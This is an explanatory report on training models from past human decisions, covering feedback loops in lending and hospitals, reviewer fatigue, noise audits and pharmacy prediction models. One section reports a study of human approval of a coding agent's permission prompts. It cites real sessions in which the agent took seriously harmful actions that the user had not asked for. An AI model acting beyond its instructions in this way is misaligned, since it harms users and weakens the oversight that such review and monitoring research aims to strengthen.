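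One of their examples, recast as a loan, shows what happens when a bank retrains its model. Suppose that 70% of borrowers of a very risky type default when the bank charges everyone the same rate. A model trained on this data predicts 70%, so the bank raises their interest rate, and 75% now default. A retrained model predicts 75%, the bank raises the rate again, and 76.25% default. Each increase in defaults is a quarter the size of the last, and the default rate settles at about 76.7%.

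At that level the prediction is exactly right, and retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call this a *stable point*, meaning that the model is the best fit to the data its own use produces. A bank that checked the model against outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though the predictions caused nearly 7 of every 77 defaults.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point. It involves three quantities. The first, ε, measures how far the data shift when the model changes, and β measures how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the fitted model. The last, γ, measures how sharply the model's loss (its penalty for errors) rises as the model moves away from the best fit. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges if

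ε < γ/β

In other words, people must not react too strongly to changes in the model. The theorem also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the bank deploys it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that if any of the conditions on ε, β and γ fails, retraining is not guaranteed to converge.

Later work relaxes these conditions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that holds however people react to the model. An organisation updates its model with one of a standard family of learning algorithms, then picks at random among all the versions it has used. On average, this mixture is close to stable. But two identical applicants could get different answers if the organisation picks different versions for them.

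A stable model can be less accurate than an unstable one. In the loan example, a model that predicted 90% would raise the default rate to 80%. Its prediction would be ten points too high, but its average squared error would be 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because a group in which 80% default is easier to predict than one in which 76.7% do. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the most accurate one are close together when feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to a stable model with the highest loss of all. Even the lowest loss can come from making borrowers worse off, as it does with the 90% model.

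Applicants may also change their files. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with real credit data, assuming that applicants could alter details such as their number of open credit lines without becoming more likely to repay. In the simulation, the more weight the model gives to a detail, the more applicants change it. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an old archive, because applicants now have the most reason to manipulate the details that best predicted repayment in the past.

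The convergence theorem assumes that the bank sees the outcome for every applicant. Valdrighi and colleagues drop this assumption. For each refused applicant, their method takes a range of possible repayment probabilities and trains the model against the worst case in that range. They prove that the retrained models stay within a bounded distance of the stable point that full information would give, but not that the models converge. The distance shrinks as the ranges narrow and as the bank refuses fewer applicants.

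The researchers tested the method in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. It came closer to the full-information stable point than any other method they tried, including training on approved applicants alone. In the main tests, however, the researchers gave the method information about how quickly the chance of repayment can change from one applicant to a similar one. A lender that approves everyone above a fixed cut-off can't learn this from the applicants it accepts. In a further test, the researchers estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random, so the method still needs some exploration.

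### Retraining in hospitals

In medicine, a good prediction can distort the data used for retraining by helping doctors prevent the outcome. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with some warning sign would die without extra care. A model that raises an alarm when estimated risk exceeds 30% flags these patients, and doctors save half of those who would have died. A model retrained on the new records estimates the risk at 20% and raises no alarm, so 40 of every 100 die. Retraining on those deaths restores the alarm, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this cycle to show that a stable point need not exist.

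Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, as Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

| What the hospital does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
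| Uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Introduces both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom the model correctly does not flag, so lower specificity means more false alarms. The second row is perhaps the most worrying for a hospital, because the model that got worse had never been used. Its performance fell because another model had already changed which patients died. HealthDay (2023) reports that the researchers found no updating method that always preserved performance.

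The admissions were real but the effects of the models were simulated, so the figures are not estimates of what has happened in any hospital. The underlying problem also matters in practice, though. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency admissions, and family doctors can see and act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* acknowledges that doctors' responses to the score may have affected the data used to develop its new version.

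Vaid recommends that hospitals keep track of which patients a prediction has affected, because most proposed corrections depend on this information. Logging which alarms a doctor saw is easy, but logging whether an alarm changed her mind is much harder. Even a perfect log would only identify the affected records. If every patient with the warning sign triggered an alarm, the hospital would still have no recent data on what happens to these patients without one. It could collect that data by withholding alarms at random, but in the example above this would lead to 20 more deaths for every 100 patients whose alarms were withheld.

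### Accurate predictions that do harm

A feedback loop can cause harm even if the model is never retrained. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

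An example with invented numbers shows why the usual test misses this. Suppose the hospital at first treats 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of the patients with slow tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. Researchers often measure a model by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.60 when everyone is treated. When the hospital stops treating fast tumours, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

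Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment harms no type of patient and a hospital gives it only to those with good predictions, the model's AUC will never fall. The AUC can fall when doctors successfully treat high-risk patients, because the predicted deaths are prevented. A hospital that judged models by AUC might therefore keep a harmful model and drop a useful one.

Checking *calibration*, for example whether 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome, doesn't solve the problem. The researchers prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, it has made no difference, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

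The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, and the hospital treated either everyone or no one before introducing the model. In this setting, the researchers tried a range of plausible effect sizes and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even among treatments that help on average. The same reasoning applies outside medicine whenever approval itself improves someone's prospects, as a loan might for a small business.

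The favoured remedy is a trial that gives the model to a random selection of doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. This is slower and more expensive than calculating an AUC from existing records, but it measures whether the model helps patients. Such a trial is easier to justify before anyone has shown that the model helps. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is cheaper, but other changes at the hospital could explain the difference.

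### When staff follow the machine

The remaining loop arises when the people who are supposed to check the machine's suggestions accept them unread. Suppose a machine wrongly suggests approving a type of request that staff would always refuse if they looked at it properly. If staff accept the suggestion without looking in 60% of cases, the new archive will show that people approved 60% of these requests. A model trained on that archive to give the majority answer will suggest approval again. If staff had accepted only 40% of the suggestions unread, most of the archived decisions would have been refusals, and retraining would have corrected the mistake.

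This loop also inflates the agreement rate. For example, a machine might match staff in 80% of cases when they judge independently. If staff accept its suggestion without checking it 60% of the time and judge independently otherwise, the measured agreement rate is 60% + 40% × 80%, or 92%. A manager might take the 92% as a reason to cut review time, which would probably raise the rate again without improving the machine.

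An organisation can avoid this by holding back some randomly chosen cases, which staff decide without seeing any suggestion. Those decisions provide an agreement rate and training data that the suggestions haven't influenced. However, this creates extra work, and staff miss any good advice the suggestions would have given. The sample may also need to be large. If 3% of requests are bad, holding back 500 of 10,000 will yield only about 15 bad ones. Alternatively, staff can enter a provisional decision before the suggestion appears. This takes time on every case, but it shows which decisions the suggestion changed.

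### The European rule

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the EU AI Act's rules on feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". The article doesn't specify these measures, so it doesn't require random exploration or held-back cases.

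The wording of this duty, which applies to systems that "continue to learn," doesn't clearly cover a lender that replaces a fixed model each year with a new one trained on the old one's decisions. Yet this practice creates the same feedback loop as a system that updates itself. The AI Act's recitals also mention feedback loops in connection with biased data, including historical data, so the lender may still have to consider them when it chooses training data.

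As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. It was due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment is 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

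## Experiments on how carefully people approve

An archived approval shows that somebody chose "approve", but not that they examined the case first. Researchers can test whether reviewers examine cases by giving them some that the researchers know are bad and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. By itself, this contrast is weak evidence that users approve prompts carelessly, because they may reject a plan just to get a different approach, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

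The company published a better test in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

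That decline is consistent with *approval fatigue*, the tendency to check less carefully as requests pile up. Fatigue may not explain all of it, because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

The testers worked in a test environment, and a developer whose own database was at risk might check commands more carefully. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing its own product, an automated check that replaces most of the prompts, so it stood to benefit if human review looked poor. All this makes 13.6% an uncertain estimate of how often working developers catch dangerous commands. Still, the true figure would have to be several times higher for the approvals to be good evidence of safety.

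### What such approvals are worth

Suppose that 1% of requests are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 13.6% of those and approve every safe request. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are dangerous. Reviewers stop about 14 of them and approve the other 86, along with all 9,900 safe requests. Review therefore lowers the dangerous share only slightly, from 1% of all requests to 0.87% of approved ones.

In general, if a share p of requests is dangerous and reviewers catch a share c of those, the dangerous share of approved requests is

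p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The table applies this formula to reviewers of different quality, with p at 1%:

| Dangerous requests caught | Approval rate | Dangerous share of approved requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% |
| 5% | 99.95% | 0.95% |
| 13.6% | 99.86% | 0.87% |
| 89% | 99.11% | 0.11% |
| All | 99% | 0% |

The approval rate differs by only one percentage point between a perfect reviewer and one who never looks. Refusing more requests helps only if the extra refusals include dangerous requests. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts. If reviewers refused requests at that rate, or 300 of the 10,000, but still caught only 14 dangerous ones, 0.89% of the approved requests would be dangerous.

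Someone could accept all this and still favour automation, because Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and its performance didn't fall as sessions went on. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. But these figures don't show how many safe commands the check blocks. A buyer would want to know that too, since a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

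Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups and a model graded the harm. For many users, automation also wouldn't replace careful review, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

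The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that he was convinced the check was better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why people miss rare problems

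Even attentive people tend to miss things they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

How often people miss a target depends on how rare its type is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those whose kind appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An insurer whose staff reliably catch a common type of fraud can't assume they would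 catch an unusual one.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so the share of images with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, knowing that it was a study. With cancer in half the cases, they missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

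The laboratory session differed from normal work in more than the share of cancers, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Evans and colleagues couldn't have raised that share to half in the clinic without everyone noticing. They argue that differences in motivation are unlikely to explain the gap, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People became much more willing to say that no target was there, but their ability to tell a target from other things didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The average shift toward saying no may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which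 can happen when journals publish mainly striking results.

Boredom may be a large part of why reviewers miss rare problems. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them, after a quarter of the searches, whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in how often people missed rare and common targets. This was one online experiment that relied on people's own reports, but if the result holds up, telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

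The 30% miss rate among radiologists can't be assumed to apply to reviewers of loan files. Most of this research concerns searching images, and the effect depends on whether people learn if they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got this feedback after every search, probably because they were repeatedly told that "nothing there" was correct. Many people who approve applications rarely get such feedback.

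Without feedback, the opposite can happen. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time and widened their idea of a category as examples of it became rarer. A fraud examiner who sees very little fraud might similarly start to flag claims that are merely odd.

### When professionals judge the same file

Reviewers can also reach different answers after examining the same case carefully. A *noise audit* measures this by giving the same files to several professionals who work separately. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes an accidental version. A customer of a financial firm sent one application to two of its offices, whose staff were supposed to follow the same guidelines. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

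In 2015, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman measured how much 48 underwriters, the people who set premiums at an insurance company, differed when pricing the same cases. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem*, executives predicted a difference of about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. For example, one underwriter might charge $9,500 a year and another $16,700, a difference of $7,200, or 55% of their $13,100 average. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that the median difference among claims adjusters in the same audit was 43%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* cites a similar problem in criminal courts, where one study found that the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

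In *Book review noise by Daniel Kahneman Olivier Sibony and Cass R Sunstein*, the economist John Kay (2021) disputes what the insurance figures mean. He objects that nobody knows the "correct" premium for an unusual risk, even after the policy has ended, and that customers can shop around among underwriters who judge it differently. He is right that a spread of prices doesn't show which price is wrong, but it does show that the recorded price depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case. A model that reproduces that price is therefore partly reproducing the chance assignment of cases to underwriters.

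These audits measured prices and sentences, where disagreement is easy to see. When staff approve nearly everything, they can agree on most requests without agreeing on which ones are bad. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 300 of 10,000 requests at random. They will agree on about 94% of requests, but on average they will both refuse only 9 of the same ones. A noise audit of approvals should therefore include plenty of refused and borderline requests.

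Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that they are careful. In Anthropic's experiment, two testers picked at random would have given the same answer to the dangerous command about 76% of the time, almost always because both approved it.

### Training a model on hurried choices

A model trained on careless decisions can pick up habits that the people who made them would reject on reflection. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this with 981 people who each chose four films to watch from 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while the others had 15 minutes and a much less stressful clock.

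Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the stranger recommending it seemed to belong to their own group. For hurried participants, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 places higher than others, while the other algorithm ranked them about one place higher.

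A ranking can turn a slight preference into a large gap. Suppose 20 films are equally appealing, but people choose a film 18% of the time when the recommender is from their own group and 17% of the time otherwise. The difference would be hard to notice in individual choices, but an algorithm that ranks films by the predicted chance of being chosen will place every own-group recommendation above all the others. An office that ranked applications by predicted approval and sent the lowest for extra checks could magnify a small prejudice in the same way.

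The evidence that hurry makes algorithms more biased is mixed. A second experiment with 753 white men found no statistically significant preference for their own group, whether or not they were hurried. The algorithms still favoured own-group recommendations, by 3.3 places when trained on hurried choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the raw choices. But the estimated preference in those choices was slightly smaller among the hurried men, so chance may explain the difference between the two algorithms. A registry entry also titled *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025) describes a planned larger test with 3,200 white men, half of them in a version where the hurried group gets only one minute.

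The researchers also examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed, which learns largely from quick reactions to friends' posts, ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after allowing for how much users said they wanted to see each post. People You May Know, which suggests new friends and learns from slower choices, showed no detectable bias. They found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

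The worry that people's recorded decisions may differ from their considered judgements doesn't depend on these results. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that an algorithm built to automate a radiologist predicts the diagnoses she makes in the moment, while its developers hope for the judgements she would make on reflection. In Anthropic's experiment, a model trained to give the testers' majority answer would have learned to approve the dangerous command. An organisation that logs how long each decision took could leave the fastest ones out of the training data, but it would then have fewer examples of easy cases, which people can often decide quickly and correctly.

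### Planting known bad cases

Before an organisation treats past approvals as evidence, it should find out what share of bad cases its reviewers stop, by planting bad test cases in their ordinary work and counting how many they refuse. Many countries already require something similar in airports. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those who score too low over a month must retrain.

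The planted cases must look real without having real consequences. Evans and colleagues gave theirs fictitious names and patient histories and kept the results out of official records. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use the same method to monitor quality.

The share of planted cases that reviewers catch affects how many of an archive's approvals we should expect to be mistakes. In the earlier example, staff refused 300 of 10,000 requests, an approval rate of 97%. Suppose every refusal was correct. If staff catch 60% of planted cases, there were probably about 500 bad requests, and 200 of them are among the 9,700 approvals, or 2.1%. If staff catch only 13.6%, there were probably about 2,200 bad requests, and nearly 20% of the approvals were mistakes.

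That calculation works only if there are enough planted cases and they are about as hard to spot as the real ones. By the rule for clean records, reviewers who catch all of 30 planted cases could still be missing nearly 10% of such cases. If they catch all of 300, the limit is about 1%. The organisation should also spread the cases across the working day, because reviewers tested only at nine in the morning may not be tired yet.

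Planting cases also makes people more alert. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more real targets when the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. When there were two possible targets, a T and an O, detection improved mainly for the letter the researchers had planted more often.

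This is welcome if the aim is better review, but it complicates measurement. A bank that plants many forged payslips may train its staff to spot them without learning whether they would catch stolen identities. Staff may also be more careful during the test than they were when they made the archived decisions, so the result probably overstates how carefully they reviewed those earlier cases. Planting only a few cases at a time and varying their type helps, and random audits can find kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

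If reviewers miss many of the planted bad cases, their approvals are a poor standard for judging a machine. The organisation can instead run the machine on the same cases and a sample of sound ones, then compare how many bad cases the reviewers and the machine each stop and how many sound cases they each delay.

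## Studies of how well models match past decisions

A model trained on people's decisions can be more accurate than those people, even when their decisions were inconsistent. This is the strongest argument for training models on past decisions.

### Formulas that beat the expert

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists based their ratings only on each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted that person's ratings from a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only after fitting the formulas, to check how accurate the formulas and the psychologists were.

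The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The typical formula scored 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

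The formulas won because people don't apply their own policies consistently. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on two different days. In Goldberg's data, the correlation between a typical psychologist's ratings and the matching formula's was 0.77, and his accuracy breaks down roughly like this:

psychologist's accuracy = formula's accuracy × consistency + skill that the formula misses

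0.28 ≈ 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.04

Inconsistency lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07. He gained about 0.04 by using patterns that a weighted sum can't express, such as two scores that matter only in combination. The formula can't use those patterns, but it is consistent, so it is more accurate overall.

Fitting a formula to a person's past decisions removes only random error. Suppose a loan officer's scores vary by 10 points with her mood, and she also takes 10 points off every self-employed applicant, although self-employed people repay just as reliably. Her moods have nothing to do with the files, so they average out when someone fits a formula to hundreds of her scores. The deduction depends on a fact in the file, so the formula will apply it to every self-employed applicant. Training on several officers' scores dilutes each person's quirks but keeps any mistake they share. This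 happened at St George's, a London medical school, with a program that copied its admissions staff.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The averages scored 0.35, and a formula fitted to them scored 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses scored 0.46. Goldberg recommended modelling the expert only where nobody has reliable outcomes to learn from.

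### What the expert contributes

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared formulas fitted to judges with much cruder ones. In some, a computer chose the size of each weight at random, and a person specified only its direction, for example that higher test scores should count in a student's favour. Others gave every fact the same weight. These are the average correlations with the true answers:

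| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

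Equal weights beat the fitted formulas every time, and even random weights did about as well or better in most of the tasks. So the fitted formulas probably didn't succeed by capturing subtle expertise. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which facts matter, and in which direction, but bad at combining them. If a model trained on an archive outperforms the staff, the organisation should check whether a simple points system does just as well, since it would be much easier to inspect.

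Dawes knew of only one published study in which people did better than formulas fitted to their judgements. In that study, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, compared with 72% for the formulas. Goldberg later rescaled the ratios, some of which had extreme values, and found that 72% of the new formulas were more accurate than the loan officers whose judgements they modelled. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

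*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 such studies covering 52 tasks. Formulas fitted to the judges' decisions were more accurate than the judges in 42 tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. An organisation with experienced staff should therefore expect little improvement in accuracy from copying them, though it may still save their time.

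In most of these studies, the judge saw only a short written profile, and the formula used the same facts. A loan officer who interviews applicants has information that isn't recorded, so a formula fitted to her decisions can't use it. If her past decisions look inconsistent, she may have been responding to something she heard in an interview.

### How to read an agreement rate

Most tests of automation report an agreement rate, which chance alone can make high when people approve nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

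κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital each reviewed a share of 213 prescriptions without help. Senior pharmacists independently judged the same prescriptions.

| | Seniors: inappropriate | Seniors: acceptable | Total |
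|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors flagged | 34 | 9 | 43 |
| Juniors passed | 28 | 142 | 170 |
| Total | 62 | 151 | 213 |

The juniors agreed with the seniors on 34 + 142 = 176 prescriptions, or 82.6%. If the juniors had picked the 43 prescriptions they flagged at random, both groups would have flagged about 5.9% of all prescriptions and passed about 56.6%, for a chance agreement of 62.5%. Kappa is therefore (82.6 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5), or about 0.54, which researchers conventionally call moderate. The juniors missed 28 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, or 45%.

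Kappa also reverses the ranking of the two rules in the earlier example of 10,000 requests. The rule that approved everything has a kappa of 0, while the rule that stopped 200 of the 300 refused requests has a kappa of about 0.52, despite its slightly lower agreement rate.

Kappa is also imperfect, because it depends on how common bad cases are. Suppose the Shanghai pharmacists still caught the same proportion of inappropriate prescriptions and wrongly flagged the same proportion of appropriate ones, but only 3% of prescriptions were inappropriate. Their agreement rate would rise to 93% and their kappa would fall below 0.3, although they were no better or worse at the job. Kappa also counts a missed danger and a needless delay as equally bad, so an organisation still needs to know the rate of each.

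Disagreement among people limits how high an agreement rate can go. Suppose all staff would decide 90% of files the same way but would split on the other 10%, with four in five approving. Two randomly chosen staff members will agree on 68% of the disputed files and 96.8% of all files. A model that always gives the majority answer will agree with a random staff member on 80% of the disputed files and 98% of all files. It scores higher than a colleague would, but only because it never gives the minority answer. No model given only the file can beat 98%, so a higher score on a large sample would suggest that the test was faulty.

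To tell how close a model is to this limit, an organisation needs several people to decide the same files, as in a noise audit. It should also look at the cases where the model and the staff differ. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (2026), a language model and experts sorted 200 hospital incident reports by whether they concerned medication, and they agreed on 192. Most of the eight disagreements came from ambiguous wording or context, so they are weak evidence that the model was wrong. Eight disagreements over obviously dangerous prescriptions would be much more worrying, even though the agreement rate would still be 96%.

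### Predicting what doctors and pharmacists do

Hospital pharmacies have large archives of doctors' orders and of the changes pharmacists made to them. *A Step Towards Protecting Patients from Medication Errors* (Rough and Rajkomar, 2020) describes a Google model of the doctors' decisions, trained on about three million medication orders from more than 100,000 hospital stays. For each new order, the model ranked 990 medications by how likely the doctor was to choose them. The medication the doctor ordered was among the top 25 in 75% of cases and the top 10 in 55%.

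Rough and Rajkomar warned that such models reproduce doctors' past behaviour and have not learned the best way to prescribe. They hoped a model of normal prescribing would help spot abnormal and possibly dangerous orders. Such a model could catch a slip, such as an order entered for the wrong patient, but it would not catch a bad habit that most doctors share. It might also flag a doctor who had adopted a better treatment early.

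A model of the pharmacists' decisions comes closer to what a hospital needs to reduce review. *Predicting inpatient pharmacy order interventions using provider action data*, by Balestra, Chen and colleagues, used two weeks of orders from a New York hospital system in July 2017. It grouped orders that a doctor or nurse had submitted together into batches, and pharmacists had intervened in 5.6% of these. The model relied on the circumstances of the order, such as how many patients the doctor or nurse had just seen, how many orders were in the batch, and whether a trainee doctor had placed it, and used no medical records.

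The area under the model's ROC curve was 0.91, which sounds excellent, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.44. The ROC curve compares the share of problem batches that the model catches with the share of sound batches that it wrongly flags. The area under it is the AUC, the measure from the radiotherapy example. The precision-recall curve compares the share of problem batches caught with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. The counts from the test data show why the two figures differ so much:

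| Setting | Problem batches caught (of 314) | Sound batches flagged (of 5,174) | Precision | Agreement with pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 312 (99%) | 3,241 (63%) | 9% | 41% |
| Middle | 242 (77%) | 606 (12%) | 29% | 88% |
| Very selective | 130 (41%) | 120 (2%) | 52% | 94% |

At the middle setting, the model flags only 12% of sound batches, which looks good on a ROC curve. But sound batches outnumber problem batches by more than 16 to 1, so the model raises 606 false alarms and 242 correct ones. If half of all batches had problems, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 87%. Random guessing would score 0.5 for area under the ROC curve and about 0.06 for area under the precision-recall curve, so the model's 0.44 on the latter is far better than chance.

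A hospital that chose by the agreement rates in the last column would pick the wrong setting. The very selective setting has the highest rate, but it misses 184 of the 314 problem batches, and passing every batch unread would also have scored 94%. Balestra and colleagues preferred the very sensitive setting and suggested that pharmacists might stop checking the 35% of batches it rated as low-risk. Pharmacists had intervened in two of those 1,935 batches.

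Two in 1,935 is about 0.1%, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.3%. A hospital might accept that rate for minor problems. But the figure covers only problems that pharmacists noticed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often both they and the model would miss one.

### Newer pharmacy systems

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many prescription errors pharmacists overlook. The researchers trained a model on 75,200 prescriptions for blood thinners from a South Korean hospital in 2020. Pharmacists had recorded an intervention for an error in 812 of these, or 1.1%. In 2024, at least two pharmacists reviewed every such prescription from two chosen days at the same hospital and found errors in 12 of 466, or 2.6%. The same kind of review at two other hospitals found errors in 5% to 13%.

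Prescribing may have changed between 2020 and 2024, and 12 errors is a small number. But Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the archive may understate the error rate, because it omits errors that nobody noticed or recorded. If routine review does catch fewer than half of the errors, a model that matched the archive perfectly would miss more than half of them.

Their system combines the model trained on the archive with more than a thousand rules from official drug labels and reference works, and flags a prescription if either finds a problem. In the validation reviews it missed none of the 120 errors, though it flagged between 19% and 32% of prescriptions. By the rule for clean records, it could still miss up to 2.5% of errors. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.87 to 0.96, and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.57 to 0.83. The researchers did not measure whether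 fewer patients had bleeds or clots.

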